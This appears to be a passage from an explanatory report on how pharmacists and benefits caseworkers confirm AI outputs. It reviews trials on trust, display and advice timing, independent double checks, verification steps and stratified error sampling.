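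Overreliance accounts for very little of the remaining risk. Of the 13 misfills that pharmacists missed with the plain display, about 12 were vials that the AI correctly flagged and the pharmacist accepted anyway. This suggests having a second person check the vial whenever a pharmacist overrides a rejection, which would add little work. At the trial's rates, pharmacists would override about 130 rejections per 10,000 vials, or 17 a week in a pharmacy that fills 1,300 prescriptions a week, and roughly one in 11 of those vials would be a misfill.

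These figures are only illustrative. The 1.5% rate covers all dispensing errors, including wrong directions, and nobody has shown that it matches the share of vials reaching the pharmacist that are misfilled. One vial in four was wrong in the trial, and people tend to find a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The pharmacists also only had to click to reject a vial. In a pharmacy with customers waiting, they would probably reject fewer good vials and might miss more bad ones.

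Pharmacists would also trust an AI more if it gave bad advice once in 65 vials instead of once in five or six, but this extra trust would add few missed misfills. Even if they accepted every vial the AI wrongly approved, misses with the plain display would rise only from 13 to about 14.

The gap of 490 needless rejections is less certain, because it comes mostly from comparing two groups of 15 people. When the AI correctly approved a good vial, pharmacists shown the uncertainty histogram rejected it 53 times in 900, compared with seven in 900 for those with the plain display. This happened even though, as Kim and colleagues report, the histogram was solid green in all of those trials. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made people cautious in general. But the plain-display group was also about seven years older on average, and five of its pharmacists had worked for more than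 20 years, compared with one in the other group. The paper pools both groups' results from the block without AI help, so readers can't tell whether one group was more cautious to begin with.

### Three papers on one experiment

The trial produced at least three papers, which a reader searching quickly could mistake for three separate studies that agree. The trust paper by Kim and colleagues has the same ethics approval number as the trial and the same breakdown of participants by sex, workplace and experience. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same pharmacists' eye movements and refers readers to Lester and colleagues for the main results.

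The papers recommend different displays. Lester and colleagues prefer the histogram, which shows uncertainty, because it led to fewer missed misfills. Tsai and colleagues favour the plain display because pharmacists looked at the pills for longer with the histogram (a median of 0.92 seconds, against 0.80 with the plain display), which might mean they were overloaded. Eye-tracking alone can't confirm this, and the extra looking could equally be a good sign, since pharmacists find misfills by looking at the pills.

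The AI's advice changed how pharmacists worked. Without help, they looked at the reference picture first in 74% of trials. With either AI display, they looked at the AI's checkboxes first in about 42%. When the histogram was on screen, they looked at it last in half of the trials and at the vial last in a quarter. They still inspected the pills, and when the advice was wrong, their median time looking at the vial rose from 0.81 to 1.30 seconds.

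The trust results are mixed. Pharmacists rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each vial, and those who saw the histogram ended with higher trust (P=.04). That P value comes from a one-tailed test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give about .07, and average trust over the whole block didn't differ significantly.

Pharmacists who saw the histogram also lost trust when the AI correctly rejected a misfilled vial. In 16 of those 22 trials the histogram was spread out, so they apparently trusted the tool less because it showed doubt about a correct answer. Some said that red and yellow bars made them slow down or look twice, as the designers intended. One thought the plot would be too much for people who aren't comfortable with statistics.

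After each vial in the experiment, the screen told the pharmacist whether the decision was correct. All of these ratings depend on that feedback, which pharmacies lack. A pharmacist at work who accepts the wrong tablets may never find out, so trust in a bad tool could last much longer.

### Advice before or after the decision

If pharmacists often look at the AI's answer first, one remedy is to hide it until they have decided. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, tried this with 50 pharmacists between April and December 2024. Each checked 100 vials alone, 100 with the checkboxes visible from the start, and 100 with late advice, which appeared only if the AI disagreed with the pharmacist's decision and included a message asking them to confirm or change it. The AI was again about 79% accurate.

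The published results measure trust, not accuracy. On a 100-point scale, a late disagreement changed trust by about 16 points on average, advice shown from the start by 6, and silent agreement by 3. Trust fell most, by 18 points, when the AI wrongly challenged a pharmacist who had accepted the right drug. That is only slightly more than the 16-point drop when the same mistake was visible from the start. The researchers treat comparisons involving late disagreement as exploratory because the pharmacists' decisions determined when a disagreement occurred.

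An AI error lowered trust about five times as much as a correct prediction raised it. At 79% accuracy, an AI gets about four vials right per error, so trust has little chance to recover. At 98.5%, it gets about 65 right per error, and pharmacists might react quite differently.

Kim and colleagues leave the eye-tracking results to a companion paper, and the trust article doesn't show which timing helps pharmacists miss fewer misfills. The clinical studies they cite have mixed results.

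In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, Yin and colleagues had physicians diagnose cases while thinking aloud. Those who saw the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis were the most accurate, followed by those who saw it alongside the clinical information, and then those who got no advice. The physicians who decided first were also better at telling good advice from bad. Thinking aloud may have made all the physicians more deliberate than they would be on a busy day.

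In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each one showed. Accuracy was 91% with early advice and 90% with late advice, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Kim and colleagues overstate this result when they cite the study as showing better performance with early advice.

On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree, radiologists with early advice scored 96% when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. With late advice, they scored 94% and 66%. If these estimates are correct, early advice gives a higher average score whenever the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. But the average can be higher even if radiologists make more of the errors that matter most, and with so few participants, neither the 2-point nor the 4-point difference is certain.

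The radiologists who got the AI's advice late revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. By the earlier figures, pharmacists working alone would first accept 28 misfills in 10,000 vials, and the AI would flag nearly all of them. If the pharmacists also reversed only 5% of those decisions, 27 misfills would still get through, about twice as many as with the plain display. They would have to reverse about 56% to match the plain display and about 80% to match the uncertainty display.

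Pharmacists might well manage that, because they can reread the imprint on the tablet to settle the matter, whereas a faint shadow on an X-ray can stay ambiguous. But at the same rates, the AI would wrongly challenge about 140 good vials that pharmacists had accepted. Five in six challenges to an acceptance would be mistaken, so pharmacists could soon start confirming their original decisions out of habit.

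Seniority could make people even more stubborn. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), argues that late advice makes contradictions more obvious and can feel like a threat to an expert's professional identity. A pharmacy that uses late advice could send disagreements to a colleague, so that the person who made the decision isn't the only one judging it.

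Fogliato and colleagues also found that a flag can influence radiologists more than the number beside it. Their AI flagged any finding it rated at 60% or more and showed radiologists both the rating and the flag. With early advice, radiologists reported 20% of findings rated just below the cutoff and 48% of those just above it. With late advice, the increase was smaller, from 25% to 40%. A pharmacy display that puts a confidence score beside a big green tick may have the same problem.

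An AI tool can also show pharmacists the evidence without a verdict. Lester and colleagues cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which every kind of AI help tested improved people's decisions, but people learned from it only when they saw an explanation with no recommendation. For a vial, the tool could show an enlarged image of the tablet's imprint beside the expected imprint, without a tick to mark a match.

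### The independent double check

Medication safety had a version of this problem long before AI, because people checking a colleague's work can also be swayed by the answer they expect. The usual remedy is the independent double check, which ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* defines as two people separately checking the same parts of a task without knowing each other's results. If a dose needs calculating, each person works it out from the original order, and they compare answers only at the end. Holding up a syringe and asking a colleague to confirm that it contains 5 units of insulin doesn't count, because the colleague has already heard the answer.

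Suppose the first checker misses 20 of 100 errors and the second also misses one in five. If the second works independently, four errors remain. If the second goes along with the first in half of the cases, 12 remain, even though both checkers still sign.

Staff often don't see the difference between checking independently and checking together. ISMP cites a 2016 survey in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential and three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

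In the studies ISMP lists, double checks caught between 15% and 100% of errors, depending on the type of error and how people checked. Grasha and colleagues planted mistakes in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and an independent check found 95% of them. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, nurses caught a wrong vial 54% of the time alone and every time with a double check. They caught an error in a weight-based dose 9% of the time alone and 33% with a double check. White and colleagues found that second nurses caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. A pharmacy could apply this by replacing "check the label" with "compare the frequency on the label with the frequency on the prescription".

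Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2019 and found too little evidence that double checking reduces medication errors. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replies that all seven studies that tested the link found fewer errors with double checks. ISMP has promoted the method for years, so it isn't neutral, but it concedes that ten of the 13 studies were of poor or fair quality and that none compared error rates for independent checks with those for checks where the second person already knew the answer. The case for independence therefore rests mainly on reasoning and on research on how people confirm what they expect.

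Even supporters of the double check want it used sparingly, mostly because it takes time. ISMP advises against double-checking every high-alert medicine (those most likely to cause serious harm in an error) and suggests reserving the check for the riskiest, such as chemotherapy or insulin given into a vein. Pharmacy Times (2003) gives a longer list that includes methotrexate, insulin, opiates and anticoagulants, along with complex processes such as compounding, but says licensed staff should always verify the work of unlicensed staff. According to Patient Safety Solutions (2024), ISMP and its Canadian counterpart stressed in their updated lists of high-alert medicines that double checks should be limited.

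Many pharmacies have no second person to ask. Tsai and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of community pharmacists worked alone, and ISMP Canada describes hospitals that may dispense medicines without a second check at night and on weekends. For people working alone, ISMP Canada suggests scanning barcodes and storing high-alert medicines separately. ISMP adds that rechecking one's own work hours later has some value, though people are better at finding other people's mistakes.

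An AI could be the second checker for a lone pharmacist, but only if the pharmacist decides before seeing its answer. Seeing a green tick first can sway the pharmacist, just as the colleague holding up the syringe can. Even if the answer is hidden, the pharmacist and the AI may make the same mistakes. ISMP warns that double checks work less well when the error comes from the surroundings, such as confusing packaging, because the same thing can mislead both checkers. On the photographs that Kim and colleagues used in 2024, 93% of the model's errors confused two medicines of the same color and shape. Pharmacists probably find those misfills hardest to see too, so a barcode scan, which doesn't depend on appearance, may be a better second check for either the pharmacist or the AI.

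### From pill images to drafted directions

The percentages in these studies don't apply to checking text. In the trial, pharmacists compared two pictures and gave a yes or no answer in a few seconds, with the correct medicine on screen. A pharmacist confirming drafted directions may have to interpret a prescriber's shorthand, correct one word, or notice that the prescription itself makes no sense.

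The AI's role also differs between vials and text. A pill-image model checks a vial that someone else filled, so a misfill usually produces a red cross. A drafting tool writes the directions itself, and when it turns "weekly" into "daily", the screen may show nothing that contradicts it. Accepting an AI error is therefore a bigger worry for text than the vial figures suggest, since most of the misses with vials came from pharmacists overruling a correct warning. A pharmacy gets a warning for text only if it runs a separate comparison, such as MEDIC's flagging function.

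The influence of wrong advice probably carries over to drafted directions, because it also appears in studies of written advice. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations from the AI raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when its recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the explanations being equally persuasive in both cases. Drafted directions are also equally persuasive whether right or wrong, so having the tool justify its draft could make pharmacists more likely to accept a wrong one.

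It is safer to give the pharmacist something to check the draft against. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* reports on people reading chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, readers given explanations they could check against the image looked back and forth between the explanation and the image more often. They also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the researchers don't treat that as firm evidence. For a label, the equivalent is to show the prescriber's exact words beside the draft, with the dose and frequency marked in both.

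Uncertainty displays are harder to adapt. The histogram described a single fact, the identity of the pill, while directions contain several. An average score for the sentence could be high even if the model's confidence in the one word that matters was low. A display would have to show uncertainty about the dose, route and frequency separately.

The finding about deciding first takes the most time to apply. If the pharmacist has to write the directions before seeing the draft, the tool saves no time. A quicker version is to enter only the details that could cause serious harm if they were wrong. For methotrexate, the pharmacist would read the original prescription, enter "six tablets, once a week", and then check whether the draft matches. This should keep the pharmacist's reading independent where it matters most, but nobody appears to have tested whether it catches more errors.

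Researchers have tested language models on a related task, helping pharmacists find mistakes in doctors' prescriptions. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, pharmacists from two hospitals reviewed 40 complex cases containing 91 prescribing errors, once with a language model's help and once without, with a break in between. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* evaluates similar help for outpatient prescriptions. In both studies, the model checks someone else's work, as it did with the vials. Neither study measures how often pharmacists approve a mistake that the model itself wrote, so a pharmacy that wants that number has to get it from practice cases with its own staff.

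## How caseworkers confirm AI answers

The pharmacists checking vials had a picture of the right medicine on screen, but a caseworker has to check a chatbot's answer against a policy manual, the household's circumstances and their own memory. The best evidence on how well caseworkers do this comes from the randomised experiment that supplied the SNAP test questions described earlier.

### 125 caseworkers, 45 questions each

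Between May and July 2025, Gosciak and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. The caseworkers averaged about four years' experience. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP in California, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

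The researchers collected the chatbot's suggestions in advance, using right and wrong answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. With SNAP experts, they picked the most helpful right answer to each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong answer. They then varied how many wrong suggestions each caseworker saw, from none to 21 out of 45, so the simulated chatbot was between 53% and 100% accurate. Because the researchers set the accuracy, the results depend less on those two models, which are now old. But conditions were easier than in real work, since caseworkers didn't have to word their own questions. The suggestions also lacked the policy quotations that Nava's real chatbot provides.

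| Accuracy of the suggestions | Average accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | – | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 63% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 87% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 98% | 51 | 76.3% |

Caseworkers who saw chatbot suggestions scored 70.4% on average, 21 points more than those who didn't. That average depends on the experiment's mix of chatbots, since more than half of the 94 caseworkers saw one that was at least 96% accurate. About 86% of all the suggestions were right, so caseworkers who copied every one would have averaged about that score, well above what they achieved by also using their own judgement.

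The gains also levelled off. Between the middle and top groups, the suggestions' accuracy rose by 11 points but caseworkers' scores rose by only 3. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and estimate that it starts when suggestions are around 80% accurate, but the exact point is uncertain because the middle group had only 17 people. The plateau was clearest on the hardest questions. Even when all their suggestions were correct, caseworkers chose a different answer on about a third of these questions. They got 65% right, compared with 22% for caseworkers working alone.

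### Too much trust and too little

The same group of people can show both overreliance and underreliance. Gosciak and colleagues measured both on the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. On these questions, caseworkers were right 38% of the time without a suggestion, 72.9% with a right suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one.

Suppose 100 caseworkers answer one of these questions. Without an AI suggestion, 38 would get it right and 62 would get it wrong. A correct suggestion raises the number of right answers to about 73. Assuming it doesn't lead anyone to abandon a right answer, it helps 35 of the 62 who would have been wrong, or 56%. An incorrect suggestion leads about half of the 38 who would have been right to answer wrongly. So caseworkers took roughly half of the advice, both when they needed it and when they should have refused it.

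How often caseworkers followed suggestions seems to have depended more on the caseworker than on the chatbot. Agreement rates didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. But caseworkers whose agreement rate on earlier suggestions was 10 percentage points higher were about 7 points more likely to accept the next one.

Caseworkers also couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. Afterwards, they estimated on average that 76% of its suggestions had been correct. The correlation between their estimates and the true accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Staff opinion may therefore be almost no help in judging a chatbot's accuracy.

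Caseworkers who thought more highly of the chatbot scored better, but this doesn't show that their trust was well judged. Even the worst chatbot in the experiment was about as accurate as caseworkers working alone, so following a chatbot more often tended to help, whatever the caseworker's reason for following it.

The relative size of the two problems depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If 85 of 100 suggestions on these questions are right, the figures above imply that caseworkers would give about 35 wrong answers. They would give about 23 of these with the right answer on the screen and the other 12 after seeing a wrong suggestion. They would have got nine of those 12 wrong anyway, so the wrong suggestions would cause only about three errors. This is why Gosciak and colleagues consider unused correct suggestions the larger problem.

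Telling staff to copy the chatbot would cut the total to 15 errors, but nobody would catch them. If the chatbot's accuracy fell after a change in the law, staff errors would rise by the same amount.

A general warning that the chatbot makes mistakes could also do harm. If it made caseworkers a fifth less likely to follow any suggestion, right or wrong, the overall benefit of a chatbot with 85% accuracy would fall from about 27 points to 21 on these questions. Gosciak and colleagues note that earlier research found limited evidence that such warnings work and some risk that they reduce trust in correct information. A useful check has to help staff tell right answers from wrong ones.

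The suggestions didn't save time. Caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with them and 38 without. In that time they had to read the question, the client's details, the answer options and, in most cases, the suggestion. Opening and reading a policy would take extra time.

### How accurate a chatbot has to be

The same figures show how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps more than it hurts. Let g be the gain in caseworkers' accuracy from a right suggestion and l the loss from a wrong one. If a share p of the suggestions is right, the chatbot breaks even when p·g = (1 − p)·l, which gives

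p = l / (g + l)

Across all 35 questions, g is 34.9 points and l is 19.5, so the break-even accuracy is 19.5/54.4, or about 36%. (The study's text gives the loss as 18 points, but its chart and regression both give 19.5.) The researchers also divided the questions by difficulty.

| Questions | Alone | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Gain | Loss | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
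| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 34.9 | 19.5 | 36% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 10.4 | 45.3 | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 25.2 | 31.7 | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 45.3 | 9.2 | 17% |

The more staff already know, the more accurate a chatbot has to be to help them, because they have fewer wrong answers for it to correct and more right answers for it to spoil. On easy questions, a chatbot that is 85% accurate would raise caseworkers' scores by only 2 points. One that is 76% accurate, as Nava's chatbot was without answer options, would lower them by 3 points. In practice, a chatbot is probably more accurate on easy questions than on average. The models seldom gave the researchers a usable wrong answer to an easy question, which is partly why the table includes only four easy questions.

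The 81% is a rough figure because it is based on so few questions, and it may be too high. The researchers labeled a question easy if caseworkers working alone did well on it, but on average only about 16 of those caseworkers answered each question. Some questions were probably labeled easy because of lucky guesses, which would make suggestions look more harmful than they are. But counting only the participants who passed an attention check raises the figure to about 86%.

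The 36% figure is also uncertain, because the 35 questions were harder than the test as a whole. For three questions that everyone saw, the break-even accuracy is 59%. In the researchers' model of total scores, it is about 48%, though that is lower than any accuracy they tested. All three figures are well below 76%, so a chatbot like Nava's would probably help people like these participants on average.

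State eligibility workers may gain less than the participants, who help clients with a dozen or more programs and don't decide who gets SNAP. They have more training in SNAP rules and would answer more of the questions correctly alone, which would put them closer to the "easy" row. They would still find some questions hard, since the questions are based on mistakes that state agencies made.

Only 63% of the participants passed the attention check, which told them to choose an answer they wouldn't otherwise have picked. The researchers kept everyone in the main results because they thought distracted participants better reflected real working conditions. Excluding those who failed hardly changes the overall break-even, which becomes 35%. But more than a third of the caseworkers missed an instruction on their screen, so an office should expect some staff to skip the policy text beneath an answer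 too.

### Nava's pilot

The experiment shows what caseworkers do when a suggestion appears beside every question, but in ordinary work they have to decide to ask for one. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, summarises Nava's 14-week pilot, in which 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County chose when to ask a chatbot. The chatbot was built into Benefit Navigator, a web tool that their organisations use to help clients find benefits.

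About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, and they sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time and varied between sites. The heaviest users worked at sites that took an active part in training and kept reminding staff about the tool, and where colleagues helped each other with it. Sites that did quick intakes used it more than those that managed long-term cases.

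Nava PBC lists several reasons why staff didn't use the chatbot. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Some felt they already knew the answer, or preferred each program's official website. Others wanted local information that it didn't have, such as nearby shelters. Some feared passing on outdated rules and asked for a "last updated" date on every answer.

Some of this reluctance is reasonable. Based on the break-even figures, a caseworker who actually knows the answer has little to gain from asking. But a caseworker can feel sure and still be wrong, especially after a change in the law.

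Infrequent use also makes it hard for staff to learn when to trust the tool. At 85% accuracy, a caseworker who asks 14 questions in 14 weeks will get about two wrong answers and may never find out which ones. Such limited experience can't replace checking each important answer.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average. Their summary doesn't show the calculation, but the figure most likely comes from the experiment in the same evaluation. Caseworkers in the experiment scored 49.0% alone and 21.4 percentage points higher with the chatbot, a relative gain of about 44%. A reader who took "40%" to mean percentage points would expect caseworkers with the chatbot to score 89% instead of about 70%. The figure also doesn't measure how accurate caseworkers' advice to real clients was during the pilot.

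Other findings were modest. On a standard measure of satisfaction, 40% of respondents were "promoters", and the overall score of 11 implies that about 29% were "detractors". Chen and colleagues found promising signs that the chatbot reduced the burden of learning the rules, but they call these results inconclusive because the sample was small and fewer people answered the final survey. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a short description of the evaluation, states without this caution that the chatbot reduced that burden.

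### When workers used a score without obeying it

A field trial in child protection had a more encouraging result. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied social workers in a large Colorado county who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the workers could see an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The algorithm based the score mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't use the new allegation.

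Teams of about five people heard the full allegation read aloud, and then one member looked up the score. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. But they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often than before, and they still investigated about 30% of reports overall.

The children's outcomes suggest that teams used the score, although those two facts alone would also fit a team that ignored it. Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 per child to 0.13, though this result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). Among the children whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was also somewhat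 lower with the score, which suggests that the teams were making better choices about whom to investigate.

When the score was available, the teams' notes mentioned siblings or custody about 4 percentage points more often and used words such as "new" and "prior" about 4 points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped by quickly summarizing the family's history, which left workers freer to think about what had changed. The benefits came mostly in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

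These workers had several advantages over the caseworkers in Los Angeles. They knew what the score left out, because their training included examples where following it would be wrong. For example, a child with no history can have a low score, but state law may still require an investigation if the allegation is serious. They also heard the facts before they saw the score, and they discussed each case as a group, often for several minutes. The score was one piece of evidence, whereas a chatbot suggests a complete answer that a caseworker can adopt as is.

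The trial can't show which of these advantages mattered, because they were present throughout. It also didn't include deliberately wrong scores to test whether workers would catch them. It is good evidence that professionals can benefit from an algorithm without following it mechanically, but it doesn't show that caseworkers can spot a wrong answer about policy.

### Four steps for confirming an answer

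Caseworkers need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones that doesn't depend on their general opinion of the chatbot. Suppose a client is a full-time college student who works 15 hours a week and looks after her three-year-old. The chatbot says she can't get SNAP because students have to work at least 20 hours a week, and it quotes that rule accurately. But students who care for a child under six are exempt from the restriction, so the answer is wrong. A caseworker could find the mistake like this:

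1. Read the cited rule in the official text, including its exceptions, and check which state and dates it covers. Here, the list of exemptions includes caring for a young child.
2. Match each condition in the rule to a fact about the household. The client works too few hours for one exemption, but her child's age qualifies her for another.
3. Record the reason, for example "Student, exempt: cares for child aged 3", with the section of the manual and the evidence for the child's age.
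4. Ask the client for any missing fact, and ask a policy specialist if the rule is still unclear.

Each step has some support, but neither the Los Angeles experiment nor the child-protection trial tested any of them separately.

### Reading the rule

Gosciak and colleagues propose showing caseworkers the exact policy text, but the suggestions in their experiment had no citations. In March 2026 they wrote that they were studying whether citations improve accuracy. Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot* presents direct quotations as a way to verify answers, but the published summary of the pilot doesn't report how often anyone read the quotations or whether reading them caught mistakes.

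Gosciak and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's trust in AI answers. More trust would help with underreliance but could worsen overreliance. In the student example, the quotation is genuine, but a caseworker who glances at it and sees "20 hours" could become more confident in the wrong answer. The chatbot should therefore display the exemptions along with the main rule.

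Staff may also resist this step. In the experiment's survey, 43% of caseworkers said they used policy manuals once a month or less, while 63% used Google at least once a day. Chen and colleagues found that the manuals require college-level reading ability, while the chatbot's answers were at a 10th- to 12th-grade level. An office could make the step easier by showing the passage and its date beside the answer, as pilot users requested, and by having a policy specialist rewrite the passages that staff most often misread.

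### Matching it to the household

The experiment gives a strong reason for this step but did not test it. On every caseworker's test, the answers to four of the questions depended on the client's details. Caseworkers working alone got 33% of these right, compared with 51% of the other questions. On these four questions, they scored 68% with a correct suggestion and only 7% with an incorrect one, far less than they would have scored by guessing. Four questions are too few for precise figures, but a plausible answer that ignores one fact about the client seems to be especially hard to reject.

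A form could help by listing the rule's conditions, with a space beside each for the relevant fact about the household and the document that proves it. The caseworker would see from any empty space what to ask next. The chatbot shouldn't fill in the form, because it could make the same mistake there as in its answer.

### Recording the reason

Writing down a reason may make people think harder, but the child-protection trial can't confirm this, because teams took notes with or without the score. A stronger reason to keep a record is that a supervisor or hearing officer can later see which rule and facts the caseworker relied on. A note like "Confirmed with chatbot" is useless for that purpose, and so is a reason that the chatbot drafted and the caseworker accepted with a click, because it doesn't show that a person checked anything.

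### Asking when unsure

This advice sounds obvious, but it works only if people know when they should be unsure. The caseworkers in the experiment were poor judges of their chatbot, so an office shouldn't rely on a feeling of doubt. It can tell staff to ask whenever they see one of these signs:

- The quoted passage doesn't mention the circumstance that the client asked about.
- Two passages conflict.
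- The passage is older than the latest change in the law.
- The caseworker's own answer differs from the chatbot's, and the passage doesn't settle it.

In the survey, 46% of caseworkers said they already got answers from someone in person at least once a day. Some questions need a person because they call for judgement. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on case notes from a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help track a family's progress towards set goals, but they missed developments that took social work training to recognise, and these were what staff most wanted help with.

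Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers perhaps shouldn't use a chatbot at all for the most consequential questions, such as whether someone is eligible. But unaided caseworkers in their study got only 22% of the hard questions right, so if staff answer from memory instead, many clients will get worse advice. A ban makes sense only if staff have a specialist or a usable manual to turn to.

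### Fitting the steps into the day

If the four steps take two minutes per answer, a caseworker who asks the chatbot 20 questions a day would spend 40 minutes on them. An office could require the steps only for answers that affect whether a household qualifies, how much it receives or when it must act. With five such answers a day, the steps would take ten minutes.

When caseworkers think they already know the answer, they can write it down before opening the chatbot and go through the steps only if the chatbot's answer differs. This protects the correct answers that a wrong suggestion is most likely to change. The method comes from research on advice given after a decision, which had mixed results and didn't involve caseworkers. It will miss errors when the caseworker and the chatbot agree on a wrong answer.

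Before an office requires the steps, it can test them on practice cases with planted errors. Two groups of staff use the same chatbot, but only one group follows the steps. Suppose staff without the steps get 18.5% of the planted cases right, as in the experiment, and the office hopes the steps will raise this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it needs about 66 answers to planted cases in each group, for example from 11 people with six cases each. It needs somewhat more in practice, because answers from the same person tend to be similar. The test should also include plenty of correct suggestions, because staff who simply reject more suggestions will do better on the planted errors and worse on the rest.

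## Sampling for errors while the tool is in use

Practice cases show how well staff check a tool on the day of the test. After that, the vendor may change the model, Congress may change the rules, and caseworkers who read every policy quotation in March may skip them by June. An office will notice the effects of these changes only if it keeps reviewing a sample of finished work for as long as it uses the tool. Sampling shows how many errors get past confirmation and what kind they are, but it can't replace confirmation because it finds most errors after they have taken effect.

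### What to sample

An office that looks only at complaints, or only at outputs its staff rejected, sees a small and unusual part of its work. It should draw cases from four groups:

- Accepted outputs, which contain the wrong acceptances. This is usually the largest group, and nobody has a reason to look at it again.
- Changed outputs. A caseworker may fix the employer's name and leave the wrong pay period, or "correct" a figure that was right.
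- Rejected outputs. If most of them were right, staff are relying on the tool too little.
- Cases that the tool didn't flag. Only these show what a flagging tool misses.

Within each group, a computer should pick the cases at random from the full list, including cases from nights, weekends and the first of the month. A supervisor who picks them by hand will tend to choose thick files or cases handled by staff they already worry about. Staff shouldn't know in advance which cases will be picked.

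A small pharmacy can build its sample slowly. If it reviews 25 prescriptions a week at two minutes each, the work takes 50 minutes a week and produces a sample of 325 after a quarter.

### Blind re-review

In a blind re-review, a second person decides the case again from the original evidence, such as the pay stubs or the prescriber's own words. They don't see the first decision, the tool's output, or whether the tool flagged the case, so none of these can sway them. Pharmacies make their double checks independent for the same reason. If 12 of 300 sampled decisions are wrong and a reviewer who has seen the first decisions accepts half of the errors, the office will think its error rate is 2% when it is 4%.

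Second readers make mistakes too. If one is wrong about 3% of the 288 correct decisions, that adds about nine disagreements. An office that counted every disagreement as an error would then report an error rate of 7%. A third person therefore has to settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing which answer came first.

The second reader must also use the rules and evidence that applied on the day of the decision, so a job that started in May doesn't make April's benefit wrong. In a pharmacy, the bottle has usually gone home with the patient, so the second reader works from a photograph of the contents and a scan of the prescription. A photograph can't show whether a full bottle holds 90 tablets or 84, so the pharmacy has to recount a few bottles each day before handover.

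### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office handles 50,000 outputs a month. In 5,000 of them, an error would be serious because it could close a case or cut a benefit, and in the rest it would be minor. The office draws a stratified sample, taking 300 outputs at random from each group.

| Group | Outputs a month | Sampled | Errors found | Error rate | 95% interval | Estimated errors a month |
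|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave | 5,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 0.9–4.3% | 100 |
| Minor | 45,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 2.3–6.9% | 1,800 |
| All | 50,000 | 600 | 18 | 3.8% | about 2–6% | 1,900 |

It is tempting to divide 18 errors by 600 cases and report 3%. But grave cases make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the work, so the pooled figure gives their lower error rate far too much influence. The correct total weights each group's rate by its share of the work:

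0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.8%

For 50,000 outputs a month, the pooled error rate of 3% would give an estimate of 1,500 errors, which is 400 too few. If grave cases had the higher error rate, pooling would overstate the total instead.

A plain random sample of 600 would need no weights, but it would include only about 60 grave cases and have a 30% chance of finding no grave errors. The stratified sample estimates the overall error rate less precisely (a margin of about 2 points either way, compared with 1.5), but it gives a usable figure for the errors that do the most harm. If the 300 grave cases had contained no errors, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% for the error rate in grave cases.

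### Why a sample of suspicious cases can't give a rate

Managers often prefer to review the cases most likely to be wrong, which is the right choice for finding and fixing errors. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and 30% of the flagged cases and 4% of the rest are wrong. The whole caseload then has 660 errors, or 6.6%. A reviewer who reads 300 flagged cases will find about 90 errors, while a random sample of 300 from the whole caseload would turn up only about 20.

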